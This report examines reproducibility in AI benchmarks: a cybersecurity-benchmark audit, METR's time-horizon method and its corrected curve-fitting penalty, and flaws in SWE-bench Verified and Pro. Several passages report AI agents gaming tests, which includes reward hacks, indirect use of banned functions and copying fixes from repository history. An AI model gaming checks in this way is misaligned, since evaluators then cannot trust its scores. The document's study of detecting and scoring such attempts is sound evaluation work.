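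Results from other fields are closer to the audit's medians. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, researchers re-ran four general, science and engineering benchmarks and found that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Removing tools lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on a materials-science benchmark from 74% to 38%, but this is a different kind of change, since a model without a calculator or code is less capable.

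### What happened to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues then built a common harness that sets the nine fields consistently wherever a benchmark's purpose allows. They ranked the models on each benchmark under both the original pipeline and the new one. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | Questions | Undocumented or contradicted fields | Models that moved three or more places | Rank correlation |
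|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 100 | 1 | 9 | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 6 | 7 | 0.03 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | 6 | 4 | 0.65 |
| CTI-Bench | 4,610 | 5 | 4 | 0.64 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 5 | 3 | 0.42 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 5 | 2 | 0.73 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| SecBench | 661 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight. The four security models all fell by three to seven places on MMLU-CS. Outside MMLU-CS and SecEval, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by more than one place.

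Someone running the released code would not always get the audit's "original" rankings. The published rank changes for Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench and GPT-5.4 on SecEval fit only the repaired scores of 85.9% and 81.4%. The released SecEval code produced a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4. With that score, GPT-5.4 would have climbed from last place to first, and all ten models would have moved at least three places. SecBench came with neither a prompt nor a scoring program, so the audit compares two pipelines that Berriche and colleagues wrote themselves.

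On MMLU-CS, the original ranking uses written answers, although the official method compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer letter. The services hosting GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not supply those probabilities. For the other eight models, the official scores still have a correlation of about −0.6 with the new ranking, so the reversal does not depend on the use of written answers.

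The team tested whether the rank changes came from its selection of questions by redrawing the questions at random 5,000 times. Each of the 35 changes of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. But this test held the original ranking fixed, and the team did not measure how scores vary when a model answers the same questions again. The team also reports that every confidence interval for the rank correlation excludes 1. This is weak evidence because chance can only lower a correlation from 1, so even two runs of the same pipeline would often have a correlation below 1 when models are nearly tied.

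Ranks are also less informative once the faults are fixed, because the scores are closer together. The original CyberMetric scores ranged from 1.0% to 96.8%, and the new ones range from 85.2% to 96.2%. On SecBench, the top three models scored 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7% under the common harness. With only 661 questions, those differences are too small to rank the three models reliably.

### A model as the judge

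In the common harness, GPT-5.4 reads every reply, finds the answer and marks it right or wrong, instead of using each benchmark's own extraction rule. It did this 486,620 times, including for its own replies, because it was also one of the ten models under test.

Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the other nine models' stored replies on 22 of the 23 tasks. Claude and GPT-5.4, the original judge, agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own marking than under Claude's. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 80 randomly sampled decisions and on 113 of 120 chosen for their difficulty. Berriche and colleagues report no second marking of Claude's own replies.

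The choice between a judge and a fixed extraction rule matters much more than the choice between these two judges. GPT-5.4's verdict differed from that of a simple letter-finding program on about 12% of multiple-choice replies. But generating new replies changed the ranking more than the judge did on five of the eight benchmarks. On AthenaBench, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.99 when the judge replaced the program, and 0.34 when the program scored new replies.

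Outside results from Suryanto and colleagues also support the repairs. They ran the same 500 CyberMetric questions with different software and no judge of this kind, and reported 83.0% for Foundation-Sec and 83.8% for Primus-Merged. The common harness gave 85.2% and 86.0%, respectively, while the released prompt gave 1.0% and 17.2%.

A hosted judge also makes the harness harder to reproduce because it can be retired, as happened to the judges used for MentalChat16K. *CapTrack* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement for multiple-choice tests, in which fixed rules mark every reply that follows the required format and a model checks only the rest. This would leave fewer verdicts to redo if the judge were retired.

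Berriche and colleagues name three other choices that evaluators could reasonably make differently: counting unreadable replies as wrong, refusing partial credit, and scoring written answers instead of letter probabilities. Scoring written answers can raise or lower a model's score. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on written answers and 86.6% on letter probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. The harness for *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, takes both scores from the same reply. If a model scores much higher on letter probabilities, its lower written score may reflect a failure to write answers in the required form rather than missing knowledge. Publishing both scores seems better than choosing one where the probabilities are available.

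### What an executable evaluator settles

Berriche and colleagues recommend that each benchmark come with an executable reference evaluator, a program that turns a model's replies into the official score. RedSage-Bench's documentation did not mention the line break that ruined Qwen3.6's score, but the line break was in the public code, so outsiders could find and fix the fault.

Code that runs can still be wrong or ambiguous. SecEval's evaluator graded 2,189 error messages as if they were answers. RedSage-Bench comes with two example runs that use different chat formatting, temperature and reply length. A useful reference evaluator would therefore need one designated configuration and some tests, like the unit tests in the British statistical pipelines. The tests could include a reply with reasoning before the answer letter, a reply with prose after it, and an error message that should halt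 the run. Printing the number of empty and unreadable replies beside the score would have exposed most of the failures in CyberMetric, SecEval and RedSage-Bench without any new method.

The team also recommends an "evaluation pipeline card" for each task, including a machine-readable version. The card could stop matching the code. CyberMetric's user instructions, for example, already contain a different prompt from its script. Generating the card automatically from the settings of the actual run would avoid this.

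A program cannot determine what a benchmark was meant to measure. In one CTI-Bench question, Llama-3.3 attributed an attack to the group Transparent Tribe, but the answer key gives SideCopy, which CTI-Bench lists as a related group. The released evaluator marks this answer wrong under its strict rule and gives credit under its lenient one. On the 50 questions of this kind, Llama-3.3 scores 44% under the strict rule and 70% under the lenient one, and CTI-Bench has not specified which score is official.

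## METR's time horizons: public code, a corrected error and private tasks

Berriche and colleagues want each benchmark to come with a program that turns a model's replies into the official score. METR publishes such a program for the last part of its pipeline, along with the results of its runs, but keeps most of its tasks private. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

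### Fitting a curve to passes and failures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They took 97 from HCAST, whose tasks last from one minute to 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems each take an expert about eight hours. They wrote the other 66 themselves. These take a person seconds (one asks which of four files is a shell script), and early models such as GPT-2 can pass some of them. A program marks every task.

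Skilled people then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so if three people succeeded in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes (the ordinary mean would be 70). For 21 tasks METR had no usable human times, so researchers estimated the length.

Each model makes about eight attempts at each task inside a scaffold, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Models tend to pass short tasks and fail long ones, with a gradual change in between. METR fits a curve to that change:

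*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

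In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes). Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, calculated from an adjusted figure of 1 hour 16 minutes that METR gives as 9% higher than the unadjusted one. The 50% horizon is 10.3 times the 80% horizon, so 4^(1/β) = 10.3 and β = ln 4 / ln 10.3, or 0.59. With this β and the 50% horizon, the curve predicts that Opus 4.6 has an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. For a 90% chance, the task has to be shorter than 18 minutes.

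Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on long tasks, because the better results make the whole curve shallower.

METR fits *h* and β separately for each model. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so nine variants of one puzzle count as three tasks. Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the paper, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

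### What METR publishes

METR released the code behind its figures with the first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates with new measurements, links to the current code and the run data.

The code starts from the recorded attempts, fits the curves and draws the charts. It also calculates confidence intervals using the bootstrap. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this 10,000 times for each model. Reproducing the whole analysis takes around 300,000 curve fits, according to the January note, which roughly matches 10,000 fits for each of some 30 models.

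To see how agents handle real maintenance work, Kwa and colleagues tested them on bug reports from one of METR's internal repositories. Two of the reports they print concern a horizon analysis like this one. In the first, a plotting stage stopped because a file path did not exist. In the second, the bootstrap did not recalculate the task weights for each draw. A METR maintainer fixed the first in 5 minutes and the second in 20. Outside contractors took 81 minutes on the first, and after 113 minutes on the second their fix still needed changes. An auditor who re-runs another team's code should expect to work at the contractors' pace.

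METR no longer has the weighting fault, since its bootstrap now recalculates the weights for each draw.

Most of the tasks are private. In the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, both the problem and the solution are public for 34 of the 228 tasks (15%): 1 of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all 5 from RE-Bench. Outsiders don't have the instructions or the scoring program for the rest, so they can't run a model on those tasks or re-score its attempts. They can repeat only the last stage, in which METR's code turns the recorded passes and failures into fitted curves, horizons and confidence intervals.

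Other sites that show METR's figures republish METR's measurements rather than make their own. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its values directly from METR's analysis.

### The January 2026 re-run

METR itself can rerun everything, and it did so in January 2026 with more tasks and a different harness. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed the definition, the human time or both for 53 existing tasks, leaving 102 of the original 170 unchanged. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

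METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and a few of the oldest would have needed large changes to the scaffold. METR also skipped models that were well behind the best when released, since they would hardly affect the trend. The new series still includes some results from the old harness, because METR had used it to run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI retired those models.

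GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It lists both old and new values for seven models, and only the GPT-4 version's new value fell outside its old confidence interval, which had a lower bound of 4.0 minutes.

Growth looks faster because the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR used the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations. The GPT-3 value was already a stand-in, because Kwa and colleagues could no longer access the original model. They tested one that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and gave it the original's release date.

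A change of harness could have caused some of these shifts. METR had built its old one, Vivaria, in 2023, and it was moving to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks, it ran the same tasks on both. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
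|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

METR's design separates two possible causes of a changed result, the new tasks and the new harness. The program-translation re-run by Angermeir and colleagues could not separate possible causes in this way. The new tasks changed o3's time horizon more than the new harness did, and on the new suite the old and new harnesses give nearly the same result.

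METR also compared success rates task by task on the old suite, which cancels out differences in task difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts happened to suit them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rates did not differ significantly, yet its horizon was a third longer under Inspect. A small change in the number of passes can change a horizon substantially. METR's intervals account for variation from sampling different tasks as well as from repeating attempts, so two runs on the same tasks should agree much more closely than those intervals suggest.

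METR has published several time horizons for o3. Kwa and colleagues give about 110 minutes in the current version of their paper. METR's January comparison gives 94 minutes for the old series and 121 for the new one, and the harness test gives 78, 116 and 119. All of these are legitimate results, so a citation that leaves out the suite and the harness is nearly useless to anyone checking it.

### A penalty in the curve fit

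METR's program looks for the *h* and β that give the recorded passes and failures the highest probability. It works with the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood. Until 3 March 2026, however, the program maximised a slightly different quantity:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The second term is a regularisation penalty, which statisticians add to stop a model from using extreme parameter values to fit noise. This one favoured a small β, meaning a shallow curve, though METR had no good reason to expect shallow curves. METR has since raised the 10 to 100,000, so the penalty is still in the code but has no practical effect.

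The penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models. These models pass most of the suite, so the data mainly determine the upper part of the curve, and the 50% point falls at task lengths where there are few tasks. A shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Weak models fail most of the suite, and for them a shallower curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length, so their horizons tended to be too short.

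In February 2026 METR gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The correction lowered the 50% horizon by 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon to about 1 hour 10 minutes. This was one of the larger corrections; METR puts the largest reduction for recent models at 20%. By the formula above, the steepness rose from 0.53 to 0.59. The old and new curves cross at tasks of roughly two and a half hours, where both predict about 71% success, so their predictions are similar in the middle of the suite and differ at its edge.

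Re-running METR's code on METR's data would not have revealed this error, because it would have produced the same inflated horizons. The January re-run used different tasks and a different harness but the same fitting method, so it repeated the error.

Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty between 0.01 and 0.2 and found that it made little difference to the trend. If those values are reciprocals of the multiplier in the formula, as in common statistics software, the setting of 10 corresponds to 0.1, which is inside that range. They were checking when the trend would reach one-month tasks, and their conclusion was reasonable for that purpose. They did not try removing the penalty. The best models of the time had horizons of an hour or two, far below the longest tasks in the suite, and the check went out of date as models improved.

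METR's update log has only one line on the mistake, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists a "modelling error correction" with a link to a thread on X. Neither these sources nor the March note records who noticed the mistake, or how. Knowing how would be useful, because the same method could catch other errors of this kind.

### What outsiders did with the files

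Two months after the paper came out, a pseudonymous contributor of one HCAST task rebuilt the analysis from the public files. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) reproduced the headline result. Dropping every task whose length METR had only estimated hardly changed the forecast.

Next, abstractapplic kept only the tasks that METR had labelled fully private, to see whether models were benefiting from material they might have seen in training. This moved the projected date for models completing month-long tasks about a decade later, to mid-2039. Megan Kinniment of METR suspected, correctly, that the filter had removed the easiest tasks. It had dropped the 66 very short tasks, which are also private but don't carry the HCAST label. Without them, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 pass no tasks and so have no time horizon, which leaves two years of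 data instead of six. Restoring them brought the date back to mid-2030.

Thomas Kwa calculated how much the first filter increased the uncertainty. Using 32 of the 170 tasks widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3, and using a third of the date range makes the slope three times less certain, for a combined factor of 6.9. abstractapplic corrected the post and admitted to having assumed that a match with the headline figure meant the rest of the calculation was right. Kwa and abstractapplic could settle the matter in a comment thread because they had the same files.

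*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced METR's curve with isotonic regression, which accepts any shape as long as success never rises with task length. A single command re-runs the whole analysis. The new fit predicted held-out results slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.1115 against 0.1212. For 18 models released since March 2023, it gave a doubling time of 130 days, compared with 121 for METR's type of curve.

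Some individual horizons changed much more. GPT-5's came out at 1.8 hours, about half METR's January figure, and Claude Opus 4.5's at 3.7 hours instead of 5.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. This supports METR's view, in its January note, that the slope of the trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model.

Korenblit allowed for errors in the task lengths and for a bend in the trend. The bend fitted best in early 2024, but a straight line fitted almost as well, and Korenblit calls the result "a lean, not a clear win".

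*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for better human baselines, based on the wide range of time horizons it calculates for Claude Opus 4.5. It takes the horizon to be the task length at which the model's success rate equals that of METR's human testers. METR's payments had encouraged testers to give up early on hard tasks, so their success rate, like the model's, falls as tasks get longer. Because the two curves are nearly parallel, a small shift in either can move their meeting point a long way. The result ranges from 35.9 minutes, if properly motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

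All four re-analyses use METR's own records of which attempts passed, so if METR had marked an attempt wrongly, the mistake would carry over to all of them.

### One model, seven horizons

In March 2026 Alexander Barry tested for METR how much its time horizon estimates depend on choices that another careful analyst could have made differently. He concentrated on Opus 4.6, the model whose time horizon was closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure.

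| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| With the old penalty | 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One steepness shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, allowing for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, a better record produces a shorter horizon in the third row. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on an easy task and the model fails, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for failing a task with a 50% chance. The fit avoids the large losses by making the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without the easy failures, the curve steepens and the 50% horizon shortens. A commenter had raised nearly the same question in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon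 of around 4 hrs 49*, an online discussion of METR's December 2025 estimate, asking what would happen to the 80% horizon if Claude stopped failing tasks of under a minute. Barry found that it nearly doubles for Opus 4.6.

The shared steepness in the fourth row predicted held-out results best of the alternatives he tried, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate steepness for each model.

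Task lengths are uncertain as well. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He warns against relying on the result, since the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

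Every figure in the table lies within METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, or at its edge. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is so wide that it excludes very little. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and the private-only row is a good example.

For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, in either direction. For Opus 4.6, it lowers the horizon by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had pass rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%, respectively. These tasks count as eight hours each, and the suite has few tasks that long, so a handful of them can move the horizon by hours.

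Training on the public tasks would produce this pattern, but so would being good at optimisation problems. The RE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 does well on others of that sort. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. That seems the likelier explanation, though the best evidence for it would come from new, private optimisation tasks of the same length.

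### Attempts that reviewers mark again

People also make judgements before the scripted analysis begins. According to METR's web page, each new measurement now takes about 1,000 runs, six per task. Staff first try the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. After the main runs, language models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacks, where the agent scores points without doing the task as intended. Several people review the flagged attempts and change scores where they see fit. The process usually takes one to two weeks.

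The rule for scoring these attempts matters for the same reason as the rule for unreadable replies in the astronomy test. Suppose a model makes six attempts at an eight-hour task, passes two honestly, cheats on two and fails two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success, and 50% if reviewers drop the cheating attempts. Near the upper limit of the suite's task lengths, different success rates on a few such tasks can raise or lower a time horizon by hours.

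The checks also miss some cheating. One RE-Bench task bans certain software functions, but Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways an automatic check could not detect. They judged the effect on their results negligible.

An outsider could calculate the horizon under all three rules if the run data included both the original mark and the reviewer's mark for each attempt. Inspect's logs can already store both, so METR could publish them with little effort and without revealing any tasks.

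### What secrecy protects and what it costs

METR keeps tasks private so that AI companies do not train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web. A model that has seen a solution can pass an eight-hour task in minutes, and its time horizon would then measure memory. METR compresses the RE-Bench solutions into archives to keep web scrapers from collecting them, and asks people not to train on them. When it tests an open-weight model through a hosting company, it looks for a company that does not keep the data.

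In 2025 Kwa listed 91 tasks by level of secrecy. Only 32 were fully private, and another 35 had solutions somewhere online. abstractapplic adds that METR has to take contributors' word that a task is private, since someone who wrote a "fully private" task could have reused the idea elsewhere.

Secrecy also hides faults in the tasks. In January 2026 METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 more, so almost a third of the suite changed in substance. METR says the faulty tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. Outsiders could not have identified these tasks from the public run data.

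abstractapplic, the one contributor who could inspect a task from the inside, found a problem with its time estimates. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Nobody had completed the task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom abstractapplic had recruited. Both abstractapplic and the playtester earned more if the estimate was higher. abstractapplic vouches for the playtester's honesty but still distrusts the arrangement.

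METR's results depend more on such estimates now than they did in 2025. Tasks of eight hours or more separate the strongest models, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of that length. Other researchers could check the estimates by hiring and timing their own experts, but they would need access to the tasks.

METR partly addresses the problem of private tasks by sharing a small subset of its HCAST tasks on request. It could also publish the tasks it retires, such as the 15 it dropped in January. Those tasks no longer affect new scores, and publishing them would let outsiders see what METR's scoring programs look like and how they go wrong. The case for keeping the rest private is strongest while the suite can still tell the best models apart, but METR says the suite is nearly saturated and measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

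## SWE-bench Verified and the scores developers report for their own models

METR itself measures the models on its chart, and it re-ran some of the older models when it changed its task suite. The scores in a launch announcement usually come from the company selling the model, which can change its method each time without re-testing its older models. For about eighteen months, one of the standard scores in these announcements was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects.

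### How the benchmark marks a repair

Each task comes from a problem already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the original problem report and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. The harness then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the edit, so a failure there means the model broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

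OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company worked with the creators of SWE-bench to choose 500 tasks from that older, larger benchmark. Ninety-three developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three assigned to each. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious fault, and this and other checks removed 68.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

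### A different method at each launch

| Model | Tasks | How the developer ran them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Three tools, including one for planning |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 500 | Two tools (command line and file editor), reasoning off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | Mean of 10 trials, the same two tools, reasoning on |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Mean of 5 trials, reasoning apparently off |
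| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Mean of 25 trials, reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Mean of 5 trials, reasoning at maximum effort |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 | Mean of 4 trials |
| Google's Gemini 3 | 500, apparently | Mean of 10 trials, three tools (command line, file operations, submit) |

Reasoning here means text that the model writes for itself before it acts. Over four rounds of releases, Anthropic switched it off, then on, then apparently off, then on again. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also added a sentence beginning "You should use tools as much as possible" to the prompt.

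The task counts differ because some tasks would not run properly on some companies' machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, typical causes are tests that need internet access and project versions that clash with the software they depend on. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for this reason and tests on the other 484. GPT-5 and o3-mini were each tested on 477.

A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%. On all 500 tasks it would score between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. The actual effect of excluding tasks is probably much smaller. When Epoch AI removed its 16 excluded tasks from a published GPT-5 mini result, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%.

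The number of trials matters even less to a comparison, because averaging more of them makes a score steadier without raising or lowering its expected value. For a model at 80% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation from chance is at most 1.8 points in a single run and 0.8 points in the mean of five runs. The difference between Opus 4.5's five trials and Opus 4.6's 25 is therefore a poor reason not to compare the two models. The change in reasoning is a better reason, because it can shift the expected score.

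Picking the best of several attempts can raise a model's score considerably. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports SWE-bench Verified scores of 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4, along with "high compute" scores of 79.4% and 80.2% for the same models on the same tasks. For the high compute scores, Anthropic had the model attempt each task several times in parallel, discarded repairs that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

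Anthropic's announcement also listed its own scores on 500 problems beside OpenAI's on 477, a difference the appendix discloses. The appendix adds that Anthropic reported the higher of its scores with and without reasoning for each benchmark, so it could choose the "off" setting shown in the table after seeing both results.

Readers can safely compare models that one company ran by the same method for the same launch. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, were effectively tied, since the 0.2-point difference between them is a single task. Scores from different launches show what each model achieved in the set-up its developer preferred at the time. Sonnet 4.5's 77.2% is 4.5 points above Sonnet 4's score, but the runs also differed in the use of reasoning and an extra sentence in the prompt. The scores may be enough for a customer who will use the same settings, but they don't show how much of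 the gain came from the new model.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3. By the time of GPT-5, it was also letting the model use tools.

### The hours before a launch

Some of these changes probably have ordinary causes. A team may plan ten trials, lose three to a server fault, and report five because the rest of the company is ready to publish. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the final hours because the model version, its configuration, the harness and the grading are all still changing.

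Reported scores can also change after a launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that five metrics had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score OpenAI listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. The hacking benchmark score for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, doubled to 11.5%, which reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell.

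Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy described the practice as "benchmaxxing", or re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves. Some of the edits raised Anthropic's scores, though, and a company trying only to look better would probably not have made those. An outsider would need dated logs of every run to settle the question. Chen suggests a simpler step, which is that a company revising a published figure should state what it changed.

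### The February 2026 audit

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that staff took the 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

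- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the problem report did not mention. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for better use of type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails at once.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. The original fix behind one task, from a mathematics library, solved three separate problems. The model sees the report of one and has to pass tests for all three.
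- The other seven had a mixture of faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16.4% of the 500. The audit also could not have found many overly lenient tests, since models tend to pass those.

OpenAI's second complaint was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. Another model judged whether the replies contained details that GPT-5 had not revealed. All three questioned models could reproduce some original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected line of code and its position in the file.

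This is good evidence that each model had seen at least some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence of how many. GPT-5 could see the answers while it questioned the models, and OpenAI checked only the strongest cases for leaked answers. OpenAI published no estimate of how many points memorization adds to a score.

Vals AI, an independent company, ran many models through a single simple scaffold for its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, or 485 of 500 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had found faulty, though OpenAI had said the faults made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. Opus 5 may have remembered the original fixes, it may have guessed from the surrounding code what the maintainers would have done, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly.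 The first explanation fits OpenAI's finding that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen before, but the score isn't enough to tell the three apart.

Vals AI's scores are probably easier to compare than any in the developers' announcements, because it used the same scaffold for every model. But every run used the faulty tests. A test that imports `get_annotation` will reject the same correct repair on any machine, and a second team that pins every version will get exactly the same result. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated.

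### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which draws longer tasks from public and private projects. OpenAI's tests had found less memorisation on that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a two-stage audit. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two groups then examined those tasks separately. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share at about 30%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

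Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. Overly strict tests still reject good repairs, but the engineers thought the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was a test weak enough for an incomplete repair to pass. The agents put that figure at 4.1%. A reader therefore can't correct a published score by removing 30% of the tasks from the calculation. If broken tasks always counted as failures, no model could score much above 70%, but the best already scored 80.3%.

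The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history instead of working them out. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the problem report.

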